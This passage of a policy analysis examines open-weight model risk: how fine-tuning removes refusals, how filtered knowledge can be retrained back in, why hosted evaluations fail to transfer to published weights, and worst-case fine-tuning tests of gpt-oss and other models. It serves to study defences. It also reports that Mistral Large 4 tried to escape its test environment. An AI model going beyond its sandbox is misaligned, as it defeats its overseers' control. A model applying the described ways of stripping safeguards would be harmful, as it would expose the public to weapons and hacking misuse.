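O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one attack of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing, and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. This assumes that the model recovers by 10,000 steps, but the original experiment showed only that the models were still resistant when the attack ended. The estimate is therefore better read as the price of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. Full recovery could cost more, though probably not enough to matter to a determined group.

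The more serious obstacle is the data. An attacker needs only a handful of examples to remove refusals because the model already has the knowledge, but restoring missing knowledge requires high-quality data that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues used a research dataset of 24,453 documents for their attack, and the project that produced it and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000. They suggest that a hostile dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

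Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, tested how well filtering training data works when the removed data is easy to get. They trained protein models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences much as a language model predicts words, and left out viral proteins. As intended, this made the models worse at viral proteins and left them about as good at the rest. But viral protein sequences are mostly public, and when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, nearly all the lost performance came back. This cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

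Together these experiments suggest that how well filtering protects a model depends roughly on how hard the missing data is to get. Filtering could be a real barrier if the data is scattered, secret or hard for a non-expert to recognise, but if it is in a public database, someone can undo the filtering in a weekend. Only one group has to pay to restore the model's knowledge, because others can download the result. If that group spends $50,000 and 1,000 people download the restored model, the cost works out at $50 each.

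#### What newer work adds

Rathi and Radford tried removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. An article about farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and deleting just those sentences keeps the material on farming. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents lowered performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

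Their durability results are less dramatic. To bring the largest model's medical performance back to normal, an attacker needed 13 times as much text as for an unlearned model. With whole-document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different subjects, defences and model sizes, but their results make it risky to quote "ten times more durable" as a general property of filtering.

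When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model filtered with their best method learned to do so more reliably than the unfiltered one. This result is evidence against the worry that a filtered model might know too little about a danger to refuse to help with it. Apparently the model only had to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

Another drawback of filtering is that it withholds knowledge from people who legitimately need it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that steers knowledge of a sensitive subject into separate modules during pretraining. Removing a module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data, and the removed knowledge is harder to recover than after unlearning. A developer could therefore publish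 the weights without the module and host the complete model for people it has checked. The paper tests the method on models with up to 5 billion weights.

All of these models are small. Qwen3-235B has about 34 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Several of the experiments found that filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger models, but they disagree about whether larger models regain it more or less easily relative to the size of their training. Casper and colleagues also cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or was poorly carried out.

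### Where missing knowledge helps less

A model trained on filtered data can still use a fact that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. Models with circuit breaking resisted even when given the abstracts. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts, none of the defences held, not even filtering and circuit breaking together.

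Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use it without the model, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, because they know what to look for and which results to distrust, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that never learned virology would be a worse research assistant even with internet access. Casper and colleagues know of no tests of this on large models.

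O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model falsehoods by adding documents with deliberately wrong information about biological threats to the last stage of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

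Filtering works best against dangers that depend on precise technical knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or a general willingness to go along with harmful requests, because neither depends on particular facts.

Filtering has a reasonable chance of working for biology, but programming is the hardest case. Finding and fixing a security flaw takes largely the same skill as finding and exploiting one. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but it can't remove programming without ruining a product that people want chiefly because it can program. Bengio and colleagues' update mentions this commercial conflict, and Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering. This is unfortunate because AISI found an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks.

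### How much of the developer's standard travels

For most users, much of the protection built into a model's weights survives. People who download a model to summarise documents or write code will mostly leave its refusals alone, and those who want a safe product have good reason to. Refusals in the weights are a sensible default. They prevent casual misuse and many mistakes, so a developer should include them even though someone with the right tools can remove them.

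This default doesn't reliably protect against the people a developer's safety framework is mainly about, because some of them will remove the refusals or download a copy from someone who has. If a framework permits release because the model declines to help with biological weapons, that reason fails for the users who do this. According to Tse and colleagues, people can also strip out hidden labels that mark text or images as AI-generated, even when the developer builds them into an open-weight model's weights.

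A developer that has filtered its training data can make the stronger claim that the model lacks certain knowledge, and that anyone who wants to restore it needs suitable data, some skill and some computing power. This barrier is useful, especially against novices with bad intentions and no laboratory training. But the developer has to estimate honestly how hard the knowledge is to restore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research goals, says that it remains unclear how to estimate rigorously the worst that a model could do after realistic tampering.

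The cost of removing safeguards is also likely to fall, because computing gets cheaper, researchers publish better fine-tuning methods, and a dataset assembled once can circulate as freely as the model. A developer that hosts its model can respond by adding a new filter, but one that publishes the weights has to choose safeguards at publication that will still be adequate years later. Nobody has yet shown that any existing method can provide such safeguards for a model near the frontier.

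## Does an evaluation made for a hosted model still hold when its weights are published?

A developer that is considering whether to publish a model's weights often already has test results gathered for a hosted service. Many of those results still hold for the downloaded model, but the conclusion the developer drew from them may not, because it may have relied on safeguards that run only on the developer's servers.

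Scores from October 2026 show that a hosted model's results can be a very poor guide to what it could do once its weights were published. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, three tests of cyber ability. Astra scored 37% on one of them, the best of the seven models compared in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It scored 0% on another, but the article notes that it declined some tasks, so the 0% doesn't show that Astra can't do such work. If OpenAI ever published the weights, people could train the refusals away, and the 37% would be a better guide to the model's cyber ability than the 0%.

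### When the conclusion depends on the service

A developer can reasonably host a model that has a dangerous ability. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Tests show that the model has the ability.
2. Filters, monitoring and account bans stop most people from using it.
3. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

Every downloaded copy of a published model keeps the model's abilities but lacks the developer's filters, monitoring and bans. The test results are as accurate as before, but the conclusion that the model was safe to release also depended on those safeguards. Even excellent testing may therefore not justify publishing the weights.

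Tse and colleagues built their framework by taking an earlier one for frontier models in general and replacing the measures that assume the developer controls how people use the model. The hardest case was the middle band of risk, where the earlier framework relies on controls that end with publication, such as identity checks and API filters. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted one.

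Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast between hosted and open models is less clear in practice, because customers can also override a hosted model's refusals by using the developer's fine-tuning service. That is a reason to trust evaluations of hosted models less, but it doesn't justify publishing weights. A better objection is that open weights also help defenders, who can inspect a model and build protections on their own machines. Tse and colleagues accept that this might allow higher thresholds over time if defenders move faster than attackers.

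A finding that a hosted model is dangerous is more likely to hold after its weights are published than a finding that it is safe. If the model helped a tester break into a network despite the developer's filters, a downloaded copy can do so too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites testimony to the Canadian parliament by David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation matters less for a hosted model, because the developer can act on a danger it discovers late.

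### What a hosted evaluation leaves out

A hosted evaluation typically covers one version of a model in one setting, whereas people who download the weights will produce many versions. Tse and colleagues say a developer has to consider the whole range. Testing a model by sending it requests and reading its answers gives only a lower bound on the worst an altered version could do. Evaluating altered versions after publication is also hard. Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models for what tampering could bring out takes a great deal of computing.

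A model's abilities also depend on the software around it, such as a search tool or a program that keeps the model working through a long task. A host chooses these tools and can repeat its tests when it adds one. Someone with a downloaded copy can attach a tool in 2028 that didn't exist when the developer tested the model in 2026.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update reports that skilled attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, fifty attempts would work about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. A host has a fair chance of noticing someone who tries fifty times, but nobody is watching when the model runs on a private machine.

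Finally, a hosted model may be gone in a year or two, while a downloaded one can stay in use indefinitely. Zhang argues that developers routinely fail to state what kind of attacker they assume, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. A test that gives a novice one afternoon with the model is weak evidence about what a funded team could do in three years.

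The danger can also fall over time. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their thresholds, so the same ability might be unacceptable now but tolerable later, for example once companies that make DNA to order check every sequence. But a developer can't count on this when it publishes the weights, because it can't take the model back if companies never start checking.

### The same tests, with and without the service

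Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on how much they help a novice plan a biological attack, and sets its capability threshold at 60. It tests three models with their refusals switched off, and estimates that fine-tuning and better tools could raise a model's score by up to 10 points. These numbers are invented.

| Model | Score in the test | Highest score after changes | Hosted | Published |
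|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 85 | Acceptable if the safeguards work | Unacceptable |
| B | 55 | 65 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| C | 20 | 30 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The case for hosting model A depends entirely on the service's safeguards. Suppose a usable plan takes 50 dangerous answers, the filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests, and the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests. An attacker would need about 2,500 requests. The filter would block 2,450 of them, and the developer would close 245 accounts. With a downloaded copy, the attacker would need 50 requests and no account.

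The figure of 245 overstates the filter's effect, because attackers learn to rephrase their requests and, as the chikungunya case showed, an organised group can replace banned accounts within days. But even a filter that forced an attacker to use only 20 accounts would create 20 chances to notice the pattern. The developer's score of 75 is correct for both releases.

For model C, most of the hosted evaluation still holds. The developer didn't need the filter to justify hosting the model, so losing it changes little, and the worst altered version is still 30 points below the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a real example, at least by the company's account. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, an older closed model. Tse and colleagues accept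 that models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation. Requiring the full set of tests for every small model would burden many harmless releases.

Developers are most likely to misjudge Model B. It passed its hosted evaluation without filters, so publishing it looks safe, but an altered version crosses the threshold. That result depends on the 10 points, which developers have no reason to measure when they evaluate a hosted model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed. An allowance that was generous for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

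### RAND's review of 37 model families

Most developers of open-weight models seem not to have adapted their evaluations to any of this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers designed existing practices largely for closed models, and that these practices fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They also propose "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4).

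One family fulfilled PE1 to PE4. Most families (at least 19) fulfilled none of the approaches, and at most 17 others fulfilled some of them.

The result doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Some may resemble model C, which a developer could publish safely after an ordinary evaluation. The reviewers also set the standard themselves and published it in May 2026, after all 37 families were out, so no developer broke a promise by not meeting it. Even so, such a low score suggests that most developers were testing as if they would keep control of the model.

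Tse and colleagues reach the same view of what evaluations need, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper co-wrote the RAND review and gave feedback on the framework.

### Publishing months after a hosted launch

Some developers keep a model's weights private at first and publish them later. According to RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019, partly for fear that people would use the model to produce spam, and released them nine months later. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, but the delay still makes it an interesting case.

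The argument for waiting is that it lowers the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was a broad consensus by January 2025 that openness should be judged by marginal risk. Suppose a developer launches a hosted model in January that matches the best in the world, and publishes its weights in October. If open-weight models trail the best by four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, anyone could download a model of about the same general ability in May. The October release would then add little to what an attacker could already do.

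This argument is good, but it needs a reliable baseline, and Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on one. A rival model with the same general score may be much worse at biology, in which case the release adds more risk than it seems to. The baseline also rises with every release. If five developers in turn each publish a model 3 points more dangerous than the best one available, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added 15 points. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

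The January tests will also be out of date by October, because people will have better tools and methods of attack than the developer used. The developer will have learned something about misuse from nine months of hosting the model, but only from users who were subject to filters and bans. If it saw little misuse, those safeguards may have been the reason.

Both arguments can be right. Rivals may have reduced what the release adds while the old tests understate what the model can do, and the developer can't tell which effect is larger without testing again. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes. Under that rule, moving from hosting to publication calls for new tests even if the weights are identical. DeepSeek's decision to approve the two kinds of release separately is consistent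 with this.

### Mistral Large 4

The French developer Mistral changed both its model and how it was released within 23 days. It launched a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights, on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the company planned to monitor the preview and automatically block malicious requests, particularly those about cyberattacks. It also planned to give selected security companies and government authorities a separate private API to examine the model's cyber abilities before the weights were published.

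This second channel was more useful for judging a downloaded copy. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that the outside testers were to get a version with fewer safety restrictions, which is closer to what an attacker would have. That is still less access than having the files and being able to alter the weights. Mistral also told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that the company had expected this and prevented it. People who run their own copies have to contain the model themselves.

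Mistral published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, but they weren't the weights of the preview. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that at launch the company described the latest stage of training as "still in flight". The published version had three more weeks of that training, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). If those three weeks began on launch day, Mistral had about two days to test the finished model. It may have had more time for testing, since the preview may have been an older snapshot and Mistral could test intermediate versions during training.

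The extra training seems to have made little difference to hacking ability overall. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 50 on its Cyber Index, which averages the three tests mentioned earlier, and Mistral gives the published version 51. That is mildly reassuring, though the index covers only cyber skills and Mistral knew the result only after the training.

Mistral warned that its service-layer safeguards don't transfer to copies people host themselves, and told those people to build their own safeguards. It acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier. The company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on three public sets of tests, which it says is the highest rate of any open model. That figure applies only to copies whose refusals haven't been removed.

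Mistral's best defence is that its model added little to what people could already download. At the time of the preview, at least five Chinese open-weight models beat it on Artificial Analysis' general index. The strongest of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, also scored 56 on the Cyber Index. Mistral Large 4 led on one of the three cyber tests, with 82% against MiMo's 79%, so it did add a little. But this defence was about as strong on 6 October as on 29 October, because rivals don't catch up much in 23 days. Almost all the value of the wait therefore came from the testing.

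Z.ai followed a similar order with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from the framework Z.ai co-wrote, so it is bound to be favourable. In both cases, hosting the model first gave outsiders a chance to find a problem while the developer could still act on it. The developer loses that option once the weights are published, and Mistral treats this as a selling point. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Journal du Net that cutting off access is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. The same difficulty would apply to Mistral if it ever wanted to cut off access itself.

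### Publication on a schedule

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to make American companies publish weights regularly. It argues that businesses build on Chinese models because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that they can't plan around. Meanwhile, the leading American companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats such as distillation, in which a rival trains a model to imitate theirs.

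The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in exchange for the exemption, a company would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

Independent evaluation before publication would improve on the developer's judgement alone, but only if the evaluators tested the exact files due for publication. They would need the service-layer safeguards turned off and permission to alter the weights, and they would have to compare the results with those of the open-weight models available that month. If they mainly reviewed the evidence from the hosted launch, they would approve models A and B for the same bad reasons as the developer.

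A schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators. Businesses will have planned around the release date, and if the company would lose its exemption by failing the evaluation, it would badly want to pass. The proposal puts the evaluation before the release, so the company should postpone the release if the model hasn't passed. Whether it would in practice depends on who appoints the evaluators and what happens to a company whose model fails.

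Under the proposal, American developers also lose part of the usual defence of delayed publication, which is that the release adds nothing to what is already public. Their models have to be better than the Chinese ones to win users from them. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

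It argues that American models would improve safety, citing a 2025 evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when common methods of bypassing refusals were used, compared with 8% for American reference models. The lower compliance rate would help businesses that switch to an American model and keep its refusals in place. But an attacker could keep using DeepSeek, or remove the refusals from the American model and get the stronger model.

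The companies could try to improve their models only in ways that do no harm, such as by making them cheaper to run or better in less widely spoken languages. Programming ability is harder to handle this way because customers want it and it is closely tied to hacking.

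## How can a developer test what others might make of its model?

A developer can test how dangerous its model could become in other people's hands by running a worst-case fine-tuning test before it releases the weights. The developer removes the model's refusals, trains the model towards a dangerous ability and measures the result. The example of models A, B and C assumed that fine-tuning and better tools could add up to 10 points to a score, and a test of this kind gives evidence about the real figure. OpenAI published a detailed account of one in 2025, when it released gpt-oss.

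### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish its open-weight model in July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay so that the company could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, and its researchers published their study of it, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the same day.

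The researchers objected that developers had estimated the possible harm from recent open-weight models by how often the models refused unsafe requests, which measures only the published version. This can be misleading. The published version of gpt-oss, for example, scored about zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and improved its performance in biology, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%.

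#### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The researchers tested biology and hacking but left out self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

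In the first stage of the test, the researchers trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. In the second, they trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking, with a computer terminal. OpenAI published only an outline of the method and kept the altered weights private to avoid helping real attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents anyone outside the company from repeating the test exactly.

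#### The results

The researchers compared the altered models mainly with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below the threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably be below High too. For a fair comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals in the biology tests.

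They also compared gpt-oss in biology with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
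| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

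The extra training noticeably improved the model's performance in biology, though most of the overall gain came from removing refusals and from the browser. The altered model still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols, even after training on material aimed at that weakness.

The training improved the model's hacking very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. It mostly failed for more ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers tried several other ways to improve its performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

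An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed long before finishing.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could already do in biology with open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance it, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. Its conclusion is a fair summary of the table, but the test on which the version with extra training clearly beat all three open-weight rivals was troubleshooting, and a novice in a laboratory plausibly needs help with failed experiments most. The original gpt-oss also beat them on that test, so the extra training doesn't explain the lead.

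The comparison with the Chinese models was also uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not those models. This makes the test cautious in one respect, because a rival that matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning is at least as capable. But the test doesn't show how capable the rivals would have become with the same training.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its method before it published the gpt-oss weights. One reviewer, METR, described its part in October 2025. OpenAI had shown the reviewers an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on an altered model. The preliminary results came from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, so the reviewers could still influence them.

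OpenAI accepted recommendations from reviewers only about how to draw out dangerous abilities or what tests to add. The recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. Under those terms, a reviewer couldn't have recommended a test that needed three months of laboratory work.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented and one of the urgent ones as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on how to make the model more dangerous, but only two of the six proposals for additional tests. It gave METR its reasons for declining the others.

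Some of the changes improved the test considerably. An earlier version of the protocol-error test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training material that more closely resembled the protocol-error test, and separately reported how the model did when researchers had only removed its refusals. Without that separate result, readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from new ability.

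#### The missing threshold

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, since the whole comparison with o3 depends on them. According to METR, o3 had already beaten human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in protocols. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend a good deal on that one test. OpenAI's new troubleshooting test later gave the judgement some support, since o3 fell short of the experts there too.

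OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower, but not how far o3 was below High.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage about the thresholds that described differences between the draft study and the published one.

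METR's review is useful evidence that OpenAI made a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities. But METR says it did not evaluate the merits of publishing the weights, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether the thresholds were well chosen.

### Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of a model called Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, about two weeks later. Inkling has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and audio. In Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes three kinds of testing:

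- its own tests of weapons-related knowledge, hacking, general misuse and harmful content, the last of these in 17 languages
- tests by four outside organisations with early access to Inkling
- a fine-tuning study meant to show the worst the models could do

The outside organisations tested for different risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, such as people with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme, commit sabotage or recognise that someone was testing it.

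The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It reports that the outside testers found nothing to contradict this.

This assessment covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study, which omits self-harm and loss of control, for example. But Thinking Machines Lab gives readers less to check on the central question. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate Inkling's hidden abilities in weapons and hacking. The card prints dozens of scores for the published model but none for those versions. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), also from Thinking Machines Lab, follows the same pattern and reaches the same conclusion.

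The conclusion is still plausible, because attackers could already get an open-weight model that was better than Inkling at working in a computer terminal, which has something in common with hacking. On a test of this work, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2, published a month earlier, scored 82.7%.

A less obvious risk is that better audio could make a harmful ability easier to use, even if the ability weren't new. Inkling scored more than twice as high as Qwen3-Omni, another open-weight model, on one audio test, though the two were level on another. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered the audio risk, along with how easily Inkling can be customised, so it at least recognised that a model can add risk even if it only matches its rivals on dangerous knowledge.

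The public account of the fine-tuning study appeared on 31 July, 16 days after Inkling's weights. On launch day, Thinking Machines Lab had written only that it was continuing to study how customisation affects the model's safety and abilities. An outsider who found a flaw in the study's method could have improved only the next release, because Inkling's weights were already public.

Thinking Machines Lab was more cautious with its next model, Inkling 2 Small. At launch on 5 November 2026, it kept the weights private and let customers use and fine-tune the model through its own service. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete. A hosted fine-tuning service can show a developer what real customers make of its model while the developer can still withhold the weights, but a week leaves very little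 time to learn from it.

### What a failed attempt proves

If a developer manages to make its own model dangerous through fine-tuning, it has proved that this can be done. A failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because another team with different methods or a larger budget might succeed. The score from a worst-case fine-tuning test is therefore a lower bound on what others could achieve, although it is a much better one than the published model's score.

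If a strong developer tries hard and gains only a few points, most attackers will probably gain less. OpenAI used its most effective training methods, its own equipment, and staff who do this work every day, which very few criminals or terrorists could match. The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, who are far less capable than the attacker OpenAI imagined. The researchers note that even assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

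This reply works well against attackers who have to do the work themselves. It is weaker if they can download the result from somebody more capable, as they can with models whose refusals others have removed. The risk then depends on the best attempt anyone uploads, not the attempt a typical attacker could make. Suppose 20 competent teams outside the company work on a model, and each has a 5% chance of finding a substantial improvement that the developer missed. If their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

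#### People with more money or better data

Some organisations can outspend the attacker OpenAI imagined. Many of them could build a better model from scratch, so they would gain little from downloading gpt-oss. The difficult cases are organisations that couldn't build a better model but could improve gpt-oss in ways that OpenAI couldn't.

METR gives the realistic example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have better biological data than OpenAI and no harmful purpose. OpenAI recognises in its study that fine-tuning for harmless purposes could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. But METR notes that OpenAI didn't ask reviewers to consider anyone with more resources than its assumed attacker, so this start-up was outside the scope of the review.

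A test run at a fixed budget also becomes less informative as training gets cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of training hypothetically halved every year, a $2 million attack would cost $250,000 after three years and $62,500 after five. The weights would still be available, and the developer's original finding would apply to a much smaller share of the people able to attack them.

Independent researchers often have far less to spend than the attackers they want to imitate. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which is at most a twentieth of the budget OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

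#### Missing data

OpenAI's researchers describe their own data as fairly small, with gaps in the skills it covers. The hacking material, for instance, had plenty on cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with a better collection could get a better model from the same method.

Testing is also harder when the developer has removed data before training, because an attacker might add it back. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. To see whether this had worked, the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, whose training data hadn't been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training the model on more biology,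 but they didn't test this. They also say that adding the filtered documents back might have produced a more dangerous model.

This omission would be serious for a model with more effective filtering. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. To test that claim properly, a developer would need to try training the missing material back in, as AISI's researchers did with protein models. A developer that only removes the refusals will find that its model lacks most of the filtered material, and may wrongly conclude that others can't add it back.

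The tester should also include in the prompt any information the model lacks, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. OpenAI's biology test included web browsing, which makes it more realistic than a test of the model's memory.

#### Later methods

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with fairly simple tools, and later attackers may have better ones. The researchers cite work in which more elaborate software helped models hack by tracking progress and dividing a task among several agents. Such software seems especially relevant to gpt-oss, which failed at hacking partly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon. A program that makes the model follow a plan could compensate for some of those faults without changing any weights.

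Tse and colleagues propose a lower danger threshold for open-weight models, which would leave some margin for future methods. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, because nobody can measure the effect of a method that doesn't exist yet. The small gains from several different approaches to hacking are some evidence that gpt-oss was near its limit with 2025 methods, but much weaker evidence of what it could do with the methods of 2028.

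#### Dangers outside the test

A worst-case fine-tuning test covers only the dangers that the developer chose to train for. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their model might have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure. Each area needs its own data, experts and training run, so testing everything this way would be expensive, and developers have to choose. The choice is easier to defend if they publish their reasons for leaving an area out, as OpenAI did for self-improvement.

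Even within biology, the tests measure only parts of the danger. Most of OpenAI's questions were harmless substitutes for the steps that would be hard in a real attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. She says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so researchers rely on snapshots. A high score on these tests may therefore overstate the danger. A low score can also mislead, because a model might help in ways the questions don't cover, such as by encouraging someone to attempt an attack.

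The test is still useful despite these limits. A developer that has tried and failed to make its model dangerous has much better grounds for publishing than one that has only counted refusals. It should report how far its team got, by what date, and with what budget, data and tools. Stated with those limits, the gpt-oss result from August 2025 is convincing evidence about novices working alone, but weaker evidence about a well-equipped company in 2028 or anyone who downloads that company's model.

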